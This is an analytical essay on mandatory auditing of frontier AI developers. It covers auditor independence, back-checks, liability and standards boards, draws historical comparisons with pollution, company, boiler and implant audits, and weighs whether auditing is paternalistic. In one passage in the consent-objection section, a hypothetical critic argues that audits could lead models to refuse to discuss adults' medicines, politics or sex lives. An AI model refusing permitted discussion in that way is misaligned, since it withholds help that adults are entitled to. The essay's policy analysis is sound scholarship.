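India's national government took a similar course. In August 2025, the environment ministry issued rules for certifying private auditors, according to Enviliance's *India Publishes Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to Certify Third-Party Auditors*. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that the rules provide for random assignment and bar auditors with personal or financial links to a project. Critics say the rules leave the underlying incentives in place. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* calls for pooled fees and repeat audits, and Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* suggests that regulators review a random subset of audits.

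Back-checks are easy to postpone because they cost money and embarrass people, and a system without them looks much the same from outside. An AI law should give back-checks their own budget and a start date.

They would also need some changes to work for AI. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, so checking 20% of readings at random produced a steady stream of comparisons. If a regulator gave each of six frontier developers a 20% chance of a repeat audit, about a quarter of years would have no repeat audit (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). Rechecking a fifth of the findings in every audit would be better. Developers would have to keep a frozen copy of each model and its filter, because otherwise the second team might test a different version and get a different answer even if the first audit was accurate.

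Back-checks suit factual findings better than judgements. Two competent teams that read the same test log should agree on whether staff ran a test, but they might honestly disagree about whether a safety case is convincing. A law that cut an auditor's pay for every disagreement would push auditors to report whatever they expected the second team to say. Pay should therefore depend on back-checks only for findings that have a right answer.

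### Company audit, from 1844 to Enron

Britain made company audits compulsory in 1844, apparently to protect shareholders against mismanagement and fraud. According to the UK's *Audit Market Investigation*, the audit provisions were ineffective. Shareholders had to appoint at least one of the auditors, but nothing ensured that the auditors were independent or competent, and many were amateurs. Giving the people with money at risk a say in choosing the auditor wasn't enough when the auditor could not understand the books.

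Parliament stopped requiring company audits in 1856, when it favoured leaving companies alone, and made them compulsory again in the Companies Act of 1900, as Osborne Clarke's *Great Parliaments of the past* records. Many companies still hired auditors between those dates. By 1886, professional accountants audited at least 725 companies listed on British stock exchanges, or 77% of those whose auditors historians have identified. This is probably the best historical argument for voluntary audits. However, investors could refuse to buy shares in a company with no auditor, whereas the likely victims of an AI catastrophe have no investment to withhold.

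In the United States, a company's directors usually chose its auditor and the company paid. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five biggest accounting firms, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts, and Andersen went out of business as an auditor the next year. Andersen had about as much reputation to lose as any auditor could, and that did not prevent the failure. The case counts against the claim, often made by people who trust auditors to police themselves, that no firm would risk its reputation for one client.

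Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which put auditors of listed companies under a private, nonprofit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The Board decides who may audit these companies, inspects audits and can fine auditors. The Act also restricted the other services auditors could sell to the companies they audit and let independent directors choose the auditor. Three former heads of the SEC, the US markets regulator, wanted to make companies change auditors periodically, but Congress did not require it. Companies continued to pay their auditors directly.

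Inspecting auditors seems to improve their work. Some countries, including China, long kept the board's inspectors out, even though audit firms there had clients listed in the United States. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared these firms with foreign auditors whom the board could inspect. The auditors subject to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' internal controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulated profits. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat, because countries that refuse foreign inspectors may differ in other ways.

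Inspection hasn't made audits uniformly good. In 2023 the board's inspectors found serious gaps in the evidence behind 46% of the audits they reviewed, although they chose some of those audits because they looked risky. Auditors also have a strong incentive to find out which audits will be inspected. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at KPMG, another of the largest firms, obtained confidential lists of upcoming inspections from current and former board employees and improved the files before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An auditor could defeat a back-check of an AI audit just as easily if it knew in advance which findings the second team would recheck.

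### Who should be able to sue the auditor?

Lawsuits can also make a false or careless report expensive for the auditor. After the British contractor Carillion collapsed in January 2018, its liquidators sued its auditor, KPMG, for £1.3 billion, and the two sides settled in 2023. KPMG had approved Carillion's accounts for nearly two decades, according to Solicitors Journal's *Government scraps audit reform*.

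Courts have been reluctant to let outsiders sue auditors. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender had relied on an auditor's certificate for a company that turned out to be insolvent. New York's highest court held that the auditor was not liable to the lender for negligence alone, because otherwise one mistake could expose an auditor to claims of any size from any number of people. Other courts have since allowed somewhat wider claims, but a stranger injured by an AI model would have a weaker connection to the auditor than the lender did.

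The court's worry applies even more to AI. A catastrophe that destroyed $1 billion of property would cost about 14 times the $71 million that METR has raised, and liability beyond what an auditor can pay doesn't deter it any further. Insurers might refuse to cover the risk. Unlimited liability could therefore drive away the few organisations able to do the audits without compensating victims for much of their loss.

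An auditor with no liability to the public may still worry about a lawsuit from its client. The developer could claim that a critical report broke a confidentiality agreement or damaged its business. If only the developer can realistically sue, the auditor is safest writing a mild report. A law could correct this by protecting auditors who report in good faith and letting the state recover a few times the audit fee from negligent ones. For a $2 million audit, a penalty of three times the fee would be $6 million, which an auditor could insure against. Deliberate lies should carry heavier penalties, with no limit on damages.

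### When should the government do the audit itself?

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), the main comparison across industries, suggests that governments do more of the auditing when mistakes would endanger outsiders. It covers nine regimes, eight American and one European, for aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial products, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors.

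They rated each regime on four conditions: how much third parties could be harmed, how uncertain the risk is, how costly it is to check a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. Public bodies tended to do more where these ratings were high and a few companies dominated the market. In aviation, public bodies help write the audit methods, collect evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government supervises the auditors. There are too many devices for officials to test each one, and a faulty radio is less dangerous than a faulty aircraft.

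For AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies be directly involved in tests that need deep access to a model or could reveal how to misuse it, such as attempts to get help with a biological weapon. Private auditors could check a developer's management and most of its security, and run standard tests that need only the access a customer has. By these criteria, it was reasonable for Illinois to have private firms audit compliance. But Stein and colleagues also want the government to accredit private auditors and penalise poor work, and the Illinois Act doesn't provide for licensing.

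Stein and colleagues estimate that a country like the United States would need hundreds of government staff to audit AI, with up to a dozen auditors to examine a single threat. They describe the estimate as rough. It adjusts for industry size and draws on the number of people who work on audits for US public bodies in other industries, about 1,200 for medical devices and 1,800 for aviation.

The study shows how governments have divided the work but does not measure which arrangements produced better audits. It assumes that a regime works well when its auditors suit the industry's risks. Aviation is a reason for caution, because it shows that a government can formally control an audit while someone else does the important checks. The industry ranks high for public involvement, yet the FAA left much of the checking of the 737 MAX to Boeing.

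### Four arrangements for AI

**The developer chooses and pays.** Illinois and the White House Accord both take this approach. The best argument for it is that the developer can hire a suitable specialist at once, without the state having to create an agency or raise money. The weakness is the one that Gujarat exposed. The accord also doesn't define who is qualified to do the work or what counts as independent, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would gain from accreditation rules, but she is right about the gap. She wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships and have their work independently reviewed, which would help even if developers kept paying.

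**A regulator assigns the auditor and a common fund pays.** The Gujarat researchers tested this arrangement, and Stein and colleagues favour something close to it, with a pool of auditors whom the authorities appoint for their expertise. They would fund outside auditors from public money and industry fees. The main difficulty is that very few organisations could join the pool. Random assignment might give a biology specialist a security audit, and an auditor assured of work might become lazy, which is another reason for back-checks. Learning how a frontier developer works also takes months, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year for clients this complicated. Three years would probably be a reasonable compromise, provided the developer could not end the assignment early.

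Funding is a smaller problem. If six audits cost $5 million each and back-checks added a fifth, the fund would need $36 million a year. Each developer's equal share would be $6 million, or 1.2% of revenue for a developer at the Illinois threshold, so charging by revenue would be fairer.

**Government employees do the audit.** The strongest reason to use officials is that they have no client to lose and can handle secrets that a private firm should not hold. Stein and colleagues propose using them for the most dangerous tests. But governments usually pay experts much less than developers do, which makes it harder to staff the audits. Officials also have conflicts of interest. A government that wants its AI industry to beat another country's, or whose army uses the model, may not welcome a report that delays a release.

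**Licensed private regulators compete for developers' business.** Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed this in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of some type of harm, and license private regulators that could show that their methods achieve those outcomes. Each developer would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. Fathom's proposal, which led to California's SB 813, is similar but voluntary.

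Its best argument is that competing regulators have a reason to invent better and cheaper tests, which a government agency might take years to adopt. But developers can still choose the most lenient regulator, so the scheme depends on the government noticing which licensed bodies are failing. The government could do this for scams or filter failures, which happen often enough to count, but not for a catastrophe that is supposed to happen less than once in a million years, because the best and worst regulators would probably both have a record of zero.

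A legislature could combine the better parts of these arrangements by licensing a small pool of private auditors, assigning them to developers for several years at a time, and using government specialists for the most dangerous tests and the back-checks. Illinois could start even more cheaply by having a state agency pick the auditor and set the fee, which the developer would still pay. The developer could then no longer dismiss a critical auditor, though the state would still need to pay for back-checks.

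### Who should write the auditor's rules?

An independent auditor still needs a standard to apply, and somebody has to keep that standard up to date. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue that governments should set up a permanent board to do this. They call fixed audit standards "actively harmful", because different bodies publish inconsistent ones that soon go out of date and that companies ignore.

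Their evidence is mainly the speed of change. Within about a year, OpenAI moved ChatGPT to a new underlying model, let it interpret images and then let it create them. In early 2023 other programmers built AutoGPT, which linked several copies of a language model to carry out multi-step plans. Most people had assumed that a program that only produced text could not do this, so developers had not tested their models for it, and an auditor with a checklist from 2022 would have missed it too.

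Manheim and colleagues want the standards board to cover how a company builds its models and whether its staff take safety seriously, as well as how the finished models behave. They point to accounting, medicines and nuclear power, where independent bodies maintain the standards. They also want people AI might harm to have a say in what auditors examine.

The case for a board is good, but calling fixed standards harmful goes too far. The 95% limit on acid gas was a fixed standard, and it worked until it became too lenient. Parliament took eleven years to update the rules. A board could have updated them much sooner, but it would still have needed the original limit as a starting point.

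A board could also weaken the rules quickly, and this is the main risk. Most people who understand frontier models well enough to write audit standards work for developers or hope to be paid by them. American accountants wrote their own auditing standards until Congress transferred that power to the oversight board after Enron. One possible safeguard comes from the steamboat law of 1871, under which the supervising inspectors wrote the rules but the Treasury had to approve them. An AI board could be allowed to tighten a standard at once but required to hold a public hearing and get a minister's approval before relaxing one. Auditors and developers would also need to know which version applied, so each audit could use the standards in force on the day it began, with an exception for newly discovered dangers.

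## Is mandatory auditing paternalistic?

Mandatory auditing of frontier AI developers is mostly not paternalistic, because its main purpose is to protect people who neither build the models nor pay for them. It would become paternalistic if officials used audits to stop informed adults from taking risks with only their own lives or money. But critics of compulsory inspection have made at least three different complaints under this heading:

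- Owners become careless, because they come to treat safety as the inspector's job (the responsibility objection).
- The state overrides people who are willing to accept a risk (the consent objection).
- Officials presume to know a business better than the people who run it (the knowledge objection).

Only the consent objection is about paternalism in the strict sense. The other objections, that inspection could make owners careless and that ignorant officials could run it badly, would apply even if it protected only strangers.

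### Whose good does the law serve?

In *Paternalism*, an essay from the early 1970s, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin describes paternalism roughly as interfering with someone's liberty for reasons that concern only that person's own welfare, happiness, needs, interests or values. A law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets is paternalistic if its only purpose is to protect motorcyclists. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002), Dworkin gives three conditions: someone interferes with another person's liberty or autonomy, without that person's consent, and only because they believe it will make that person better off.

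The word "only" lets lawmakers avoid the charge of paternalism by citing any cost to others. Dworkin mentions a Rhode Island court that upheld a helmet law because an injured rider might need public support. He found this reasoning dubious, and it would justify almost any restriction, since nearly every injury costs someone else money. Supporters of AI audits therefore need to point to a substantial risk to other people, not a small cost that a user's mistake imposes on everyone else.

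Some laws restrict one group to protect another. A ban on making cigarettes restricts manufacturers to protect smokers, and a limit on factory fumes restricts manufacturers to protect the neighbours. Dworkin treats these cases differently because smokers can avoid the harm by not smoking, while the neighbours cannot avoid breathing the fumes. He calls the cigarette ban "impure" paternalism because it restricts one group for the good of another that could have protected itself. He suggests that such a ban may need a stronger justification than a helmet law, since the manufacturers lose some liberty without getting the benefit.

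John Stuart Mill's harm principle, from *On Liberty* (1859), allows society to coerce a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, never just for the adult's own good. In *Principles of Political Economy*, Mill set a stricter test for legal prohibitions. He put the burden of proof on whoever wanted one, even for conduct that affects other people, and wrote that a "merely constructive or presumptive injury" would not justify it. This test is hard for AI audits to meet because the catastrophes that most worry legislators have not happened. However, an audit is much less restrictive than a prohibition, and it is one of the few ways to find out whether the danger is more than presumptive.

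Mill also distinguished two ways for a government to intervene. It can issue commands and punish people who disobey, which he called authoritative interference, or it can give advice and publish information that people are free to ignore. He thought commands needed a much stronger justification and complained that governments seldom tried the alternative.

A published audit report gives readers information they can use as they like, but an audit law also orders the developer to open its files or pay a penalty. The defense that audits are "just transparency" is therefore a good answer to the user but not to the developer, who is entitled to ask what harm to others justifies the order.

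### Developers, users and everyone else

Mandatory auditing isn't paternalistic towards the invented developer, because the law doesn't impose it for the developer's own good. It does most obviously restrict the developer's liberty, since the developer has to pay for an audit, answer questions and perhaps delay a release. A rule that made the company protect its weights from thieves would also save it from losing valuable property. If that were the only reason for the rule, the company could fairly reply that its property was its own business. The better reason is that thieves might use the model to harm others.

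Another reason to doubt that mandatory audits are paternalistic toward developers is that developers may want the rule themselves. Dworkin discusses a law that limits the working week to 40 hours. Every employee might want shorter hours, yet each could gain by working longer while the others went home, so the law gives them something they want but can't get by acting alone. Frontier developers may be in a similar position if each would like another month of testing but fears that a rival will release first. This argument works only to the extent that developers want the rule. OpenAI and Anthropic have each supported some bills for outside checks, but a company that thinks the extra month is pointless wouldn't benefit in this way.

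The paying user is the difficult case. Suppose a man pays $20 a month for a chatbot and follows its advice about an extreme diet. An audit law that forced the developer to withdraw that advice for his sake would be impure paternalism, like the cigarette ban, because he could have ignored the chatbot.

But he needs good information to choose well. Dworkin says that if a smoker doesn't know the facts about smoking, the remedy is education and warnings. Soft paternalism rests on a similar idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with Mill's example of a person about to step onto a damaged bridge. If there is no way to warn him in time, a passer-by may hold him back to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, a soft paternalist has to let him go. An audit report that gives the chatbot's error rate on medical questions serves the same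 purpose as a warning about the bridge. Dworkin and Mill both allow much more interference with children who are too young to judge.

Bystanders have made no choice about the risk. Bartrip quotes a witness who described a boiler explosion at a bobbin factory next to a school. The factory collapsed onto children in the playground, burying 25 of them and killing eight. The children had not agreed to work near a boiler and could not have asked to see it. Somebody who catches a disease that a stranger made with a model's help is in much the same position. Requiring the owner to accept a check to protect bystanders is not paternalism by Dworkin's definition or Mill's.

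A future victim has even fewer ways to protect herself. If a thief copies a model's weights tomorrow, the theft might harm a child who is now three in 15 years' time. She can't refuse the product, sue in advance or vote on the law. Mill was suspicious of irrevocable decisions even when people made them about their own distant interests, because they could not yet know from experience how the decisions would turn out. A company's irrevocable decision for somebody else deserves more suspicion. The child may also benefit from AI, for example if it helps researchers find a medicine a few years sooner, so her interests don't settle how strict an audit should be. But a developer can't treat its customers' acceptance of the terms of service as her consent.

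Congress designed the Steamboat Act of 1852 mainly to protect passengers, who could have chosen not to travel, so by Dworkin's test it was at least partly paternalistic. Its defenders could reply that passengers were unable to judge whether a boiler was safe. Defenders of frontier AI audits need that reply less often, because the worst harms from these systems would mostly fall on people who never chose to use them.

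### The committee that trusted the owners

The responsibility objection had its greatest influence in 1870 and 1871, when a Select Committee of the British House of Commons investigated boiler explosions. The committee considered five proposals. Four would have required inspection by the government, local authorities, district boards or another body the government recognised. The fifth would have left inspection voluntary and relied on the threat of prosecution or compensation.

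Bartrip reports that the Committee rejected every version of compulsory inspection. It thought that explosions, especially those an inspector could have prevented, were too rare to justify compulsion, and it feared that inspection would weaken steam users' sense of responsibility for safety. The *Bradford Observer* likewise warned in 1879 that government inspection would "take the responsibility off everybody".

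The Committee instead proposed a fairly tough law that would make the user of a boiler responsible for the competence of his staff and the condition of his machinery. After an explosion, he would have to prove that the boiler had been in good order and that the cause was beyond his control. An injured worker would no longer lose his case because a fellow worker had been negligent, as he did under the rule of common employment. The Committee also wanted an official investigation of every explosion.

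For AI, a similar law might make a developer pay for harm its model helped to cause unless it could prove that it had taken every reasonable precaution. This is a serious alternative to an audit, with the advantage that nobody in government needs to know how the model works. But Parliament never passed the Committee's liability rules. Three Committee members and another MP introduced a bill in July 1871 but ran out of time, and they tried again in 1872 without success. Owners remained free from inspection without taking on the responsibility that was supposed to replace it.

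Existing law did little to make steam users careful. A boiler-maker told the Committee that "nobody seems to suffer very much except those who are hurt by the explosion". Few injured workers could afford a lawsuit. In 1840 a factory inspector told Parliament that a coroner's jury had imposed a £10 penalty after an explosion, and that juries rarely imposed any penalty. From 1846 the families of people killed in accidents could claim damages, but an engineer testified in 1871 that he had never heard of a claim against a steam user.

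The responsibility objection was also convenient for the people who made it. At least eleven of the Committee's members came from manufacturing or trade, including four cotton-spinners. No trade union official gave evidence. According to Bartrip, opponents made the same argument against almost every proposal to extend government safety inspection in mines, factories and railways. The argument may still be right, but one would expect people who sincerely held it to worry about private inspection too.

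The Manchester association had warned that insurance would make owners careless, and its rules stated that its inspectors' advice did not replace the members' own responsibility. But in 1870 its founder, William Fairbairn, insisted that if an owner had submitted to inspection and the inspector had done his work, neither could be blamed for an explosion. This is the loss of responsibility the Committee feared, and it came from private inspection. The danger seems to depend less on who employs the inspector than on how much passing an inspection helps the owner in court.

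California came close to making Fairbairn's mistake when the first plan for SB 813 included a complete legal defence. The legislature was right to remove it, because a developer that stays fully liable after a clean audit has as much reason to be careful as it had before.

Relying on liability alone would be much riskier for AI than for boilers, because a catastrophe could cost far more than the company is worth. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance this year of causing an epidemic that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but victims could collect at most $20 billion, so the expected cost to the company's owners is at most $20 million. Even with perfect courts, lawsuits would give the owners no financial reason to spend more than $20 million on a safeguard that eliminated the risk. A law could narrow the gap by requiring the developer to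 buy insurance, but a sensible insurer would want to inspect the company before selling it a policy.

### Do inspected firms become careless?

Researchers can test the responsibility objection. If inspection makes managers careless, injuries should rise after an inspector's visit, or any improvement should soon fade.

Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, tested the effects of safety inspections in California. Between 1996 and 2006, the state's workplace safety agency chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection at random. Random selection avoids a common bias. Inspectors usually go where there has just been an accident, and injuries tend to fall after an unusually bad year whether or not anyone visits, so an inspection can look more effective than it was.

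Levine and his co-authors compared 409 inspected firms with 409 others, each matched to an inspected firm in the same industry and region with a similar number of employees. All the firms had a single site and at least ten workers. The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of the firms' own safety logs. Inspectors often make a firm keep fuller logs, which can make injuries appear to increase when only the record-keeping has improved.

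Inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries afterwards than the comparison firms, and their injury claims cost 26% less. Levine (2012) testified to Congress that there was evidence that the fall in injuries lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. Some managers may still have relaxed after passing an inspection, but if so, the improvements at other inspected firms more than made up for it.

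The inspections did no detectable damage to business. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed or disappeared from the records, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The estimated effect on sales was an increase of 0.2%, but the margin of error ran from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%, so the study could have missed a sizable loss of sales.

Levine estimated that each inspection saved roughly $230,000 in medical costs and lost earnings over five years. He acknowledged that this involved many assumptions, including that all these costs fell by 26%, as compensation claims did. If they fell by only 9.4%, as the number of injuries did, the saving would be about $85,000.

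The comparison was also less random than the title suggests. The agency chose firms by lottery, but the researchers didn't have the list it had chosen from, so they had to find similar firms to compare them with. Inspectors could also skip a firm that the lottery had picked, and some of these firms may have ended up in the comparison group. For these reasons, the US Department of Labor rated the study's evidence of cause and effect as "moderate" and was fairly confident that inspections caused at least part of the improvement.

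The same researchers later studied a federal programme that had a proper record of its lottery, and the results were less impressive. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* covers 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates, mostly factories, warehouses, transport firms and nursing homes. Over the year of the inspection and the next three, workplaces chosen by the lottery had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work. Inspectors reached only about 80% of the chosen workplaces, and the estimated fall at those was 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. An inspection cost the agency about $3,400, so it spent roughly $4,250 for each serious injury avoided, not counting what employers spent.

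Arnold Ventures, which funded the work, calls this result highly suggestive but not yet strong. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time, and researchers usually want that figure below 5%. The true effect may be somewhat larger than 4%, because within three years inspectors also visited about a quarter of the workplaces that the lottery had passed over. Inspections had no significant effect on business.

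Neither study supports the claim that inspection makes employers careless on balance. The smaller federal estimate is probably the better guide to how much a single inspection helps, at least in workplaces that are already dangerous.

The Select Committee might still object that these studies measured the effect of an actual visit, while it feared the effect of owners knowing that the state had taken charge of safety. Workplaces in both groups were already subject to compulsory safety law and knew that an inspector could come. If such a system made every employer slightly more careless, neither study would detect it. The fall in explosions after the 1852 steamboat law is some evidence against such an effect, since that law tightened inspection for nearly all passenger boats on the rivers at once.

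The studies are weaker evidence about private AI audits. The inspectors were public employees who enforced safety rules, not firms that the employer had chosen and paid. Injuries at work are also common enough that a manager who grows careless soon sees the results, whereas a developer that grew careless about a rare catastrophe might see nothing for years. The pollution audits in Gujarat are closer in one respect, because the auditors were private, and plants there polluted less when the auditors had reason to be honest. But nobody has tested whether a favourable audit makes an AI company less careful.

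### Does the inspector have to know best?

The philosopher Herbert Spencer made a forceful version of the knowledge objection in his essay *Over-Legislation* (July 1853). He accepted that the state should protect people from one another, which he considered fairly simple. He thought pursuing their good for them was far harder, because the state would have to "know each man's needs better than he knows them himself".

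Spencer also doubted that officials would care enough. When people don't organise to get something for themselves, he argued, they elect legislators, who appoint officials to get it for them. These legislators and officials have the same faults as everyone else and usually suffer less from the problem, so he saw no reason to expect more effort from them than from the people themselves.

Spencer's evidence was a long list of things that had failed after officials approved them. The steamship *Amazon* burned although the Admiralty had certified her. An iron bridge at Chester passed inspection and later dropped a train into the river Dee. A locomotive burst at Brighton ten days after the state had approved it. He added that railway accidents had increased since inspection began.

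A list of failures can't show whether inspection works, because it leaves out the engines that inspectors stopped and the approved ones that ran safely. Railway traffic was also growing quickly, so one would expect more accidents even if each journey had become safer. He needed to compare accident rates before and after inspection began, as researchers later did for American steamboats.

Spencer's best example is London's building law, which required walls of a certain thickness. He pointed out that a builder could leave the two layers of a wall unconnected, get the surveyor's approval and then remove the inner layer. The surveyor had measured the wall correctly, but the builder knew more about walls and knew when the inspection would be over. An AI developer has a much larger advantage over its auditor than the builder had over the surveyor.

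Mill stated the knowledge objection more carefully. Even a government that knew more than any single citizen, he wrote, would know less than all of them together, and people who are free to compete will try many methods where officials impose one. He quoted Roland, a French minister during the Revolution, who had watched inspectors cut up 80 to 100 pieces of cloth in one week. One group of manufacturers got into trouble for making a cloth called shag from worsted, as the English did, when the regulations required mohair. In 1869, Henry Hiller of the National Boiler Insurance Company similarly warned the British government that a code of regulations would interfere with improvements to boilers.

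This concern is common in current arguments about AI. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that AI was "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". The trade groups that called the Illinois audit premature in 2026, because few standards existed, made a narrower and better version of this argument. If nobody yet knows which safety methods work, a law that requires one of them, such as a particular kind of filter, could prevent developers from finding a better one, much as requiring mohair would.

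An audit doesn't have to prescribe a method, however. An auditor who only checks whether a developer kept its promises doesn't claim to understand biology or machine learning better than the developer's staff do. The knowledge objection is therefore weak against the audit that Illinois requires, but much stronger against the one in the FRONTIER Act, which would have an outsider judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. But the audits that are easiest to defend against Spencer protect bystanders least.

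Even a company that understands its business perfectly has its own interests. Mill's general rule was that people understand their own affairs and care about them more than the government does. That is a reason to let developers choose their own offices and programming languages, but not to let them decide how much danger strangers should bear, since the strangers' safety isn't the developers' own affair. An official needs no special insight into people's needs to conclude that they don't want to catch an engineered disease. Spencer himself counted protection against other people among the state's proper duties, although he would probably have preferred lawsuits to inspectors.

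Mill also made an exception for business that people can manage only through agents. He thought government management was usually careless, but he said the same of companies whose shareholders leave the work to directors. A frontier developer with thousands of employees and outside investors is closer to that kind of company than to a business run by an owner who bears its losses.

### What would informed adults lose?

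The best-known recent statements of the consent objection are about what AI systems may say to adults, not about audits for catastrophic risk. In February 2025 the US vice president, JD Vance, told an AI summit in Paris that protecting children online was very different from preventing "a grown man or woman from accessing an opinion" that the government considers misinformation. That September Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to treat adult users like adults, "extending freedom as far as possible without causing harm". His position is very close to Mill's harm principle, but he was explaining the company's own rules, not attacking a law.

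A critic of audits could build a strong argument from these statements. Audits may begin with biological weapons, but the same auditors will soon have access to everything else the model does. Officials get the blame if a model hurts someone and little credit if it helps, so they will keep asking for more caution. They can nearly always describe a risk to the user as a risk to others, as the Rhode Island court did with motorcyclists. The developer will pass the restrictions on to users, and the model will refuse to discuss adults' medicines, politics or sex lives with them, though no legislature voted for that.

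Dworkin thought some paternalism was justified, but he wrote that sensible people would limit lawmakers' power to protect them from themselves, because lawmakers can be ignorant, malicious or stupid. He gave American drug laws as an example. An audit that delays a useful model for three months also harms people who have not agreed to wait, such as a patient who might have got a diagnosis from the model.

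The consent objection succeeds when the user is an adult, knows the risk and is the only person likely to suffer. For example, a woman might talk to an AI companion for six hours a day, know of the evidence that this may make her lonelier, and prefer to continue. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine addiction to AI, and an auditor could reasonably publish how common such heavy use is. But the state would be acting paternalistically if it used that finding to take her companion away. Dworkin would perhaps allow this if the habit were destroying her ability to make choices, but he would put a heavy burden of proof on the authorities.

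The objection that mandatory auditing is paternalistic succeeds less often than its supporters might think, because it depends on users having meaningfully consented to the risk. Nineteenth-century courts applied the doctrine of *volenti non fit injuria*, under which a person who willingly accepts a risk can't claim for the injury. Bartrip lists it among the obstacles that defeated injured workers. A mill hand working above a boiler had "accepted" the risk only by going to work. A user who clicks through a chatbot's terms of service has accepted the risk in much the same way, unless someone independent has told him how often the product fails.

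The consent objection fails entirely for bystanders, because users can't consent to an epidemic on their neighbours' behalf, however well they understand the risk.

How much an adult loses also depends on what the law does with the audit:

| Design | What the developer must do | What an informed adult loses |
|---|---|---|
| Audit and publish | Let the auditor in and publish the findings | Almost nothing, except perhaps a slightly higher price |
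| Audit as a condition of sale | Complete an audit before offering the model | The choice of buying an unaudited model, and some time |
| Audit with power to withdraw | Fix a serious fault or stop offering the model | A product that he or she may already depend on |

Auditing AI systems and publishing the results fits Mill's preference for information over commands, at least from the user's side. Nobody loses an option when the state publishes an error rate, so the charge of paternalism has little weight. Some people would still call the policy paternalistic. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who has argued for "nudging" people towards better choices, counts warnings and disclosures as nudges, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

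Making an audit a condition of sale takes away users' choice to buy an unaudited model. Dworkin lists professional licensing as an example of paternalism because it stops patients from seeing an unlicensed doctor even if they want to. If a model could endanger only its users, a clear "not audited" label would respect their choice better than a ban. But a label wouldn't protect other people from a model that could help someone make a weapon, because they aren't the ones reading it. A legislature could therefore require audits only for catastrophic risks to third parties and rely on publication for other risks.

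The length of the delay matters too. Dworkin contrasts a seat-belt law, which hardly interferes with driving, with a ban on mountain-climbing, which could take away something central to a climber's life. A two-week wait for a new model is closer to the seat-belt law, but a year's wait would be close to a ban because developers replace their models every few months.

Dworkin also points out that a drug manufacturer must show evidence that a new drug is safe, whereas a citizen shouldn't have to prove that his own habits do him no harm. A company that offers a model to millions of people resembles the manufacturer. It would be much harder to justify making a person get an audit before running a small model on her own laptop, and the laws on frontier developers don't require that.

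The power to withdraw a model needs the most care because it could hurt people who have done nothing wrong and had planned their work around the product. Dworkin proposed that the state should always use the least restrictive means that achieves its purpose, even if that is expensive or inconvenient. He meant this for paternalistic laws, but it is a good rule here too. If an auditor found that the invented developer's filter now stopped only 60% of dangerous biological requests, the regulator could first order the company to block that whole subject for everyone except verified laboratories, which would hardly affect a translator or a programmer. The regulator should be able to suspend the entire model only if the narrower order failed or the danger was too urgent to try it first, and the developer should then get a prompt hearing before a judge.

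## Would audits give false assurance or protect the largest firms from competition?

A badly designed audit law could both give false assurance and protect the largest firms from competition. For years a German certifier approved a French maker of breast implants without discovering that it was using unapproved industrial silicone. Auditors of Europe's largest online platforms check well over a hundred legal duties, but have often declined to judge the most important ones. The danger to competition is smaller as long as the law exempts small developers. A developer at Illinois's revenue threshold of $500 million might spend 1–3% of its revenue on an audit, while one below the threshold would spend nothing.

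### The certified breast implants

More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received implants from the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) before the implants left the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015). To sell them in Europe, PIP needed a certificate from a "notified body", a private company authorised by a government and paid by the manufacturer. PIP used TÜV Rheinland, a large German inspection company.

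PIP gave the certifier's auditors a design file, manufacturing records and instructions, all of which described an approved gel. It hid every sign of the other gel it was using, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021). Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who sued, argued that the certifier had visited only eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. Simmons & Simmons' *EU Court Ruling raises questions regarding Notified Body liability* reports that she also claimed the certifier never inspected PIP's business records or had anyone examine the implants. Invoices might have shown that PIP was buying too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it sold.

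French authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010. Medical Xpress (2013) reported that more than 16,000 women had their implants removed by late 2013, although health officials did not consider the implants toxic or expect them to raise the risk of breast cancer. Lawyers for the victims said TÜV Rheinland should have tested samples or made unannounced visits, but the company replied that this had never been its job.

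The EU's highest court largely agreed. It ruled in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to visit unannounced, examine devices or read business records, but had to act if it saw evidence that a device might not comply (summarised in Irish Legal News, *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity*). French courts then disagreed about whether such evidence existed. In January 2021 a court in Versailles found that TÜV Rheinland had done its job properly. Four months later a court in Paris held it partly liable to some patients, because it could have taken further steps from September 2006.

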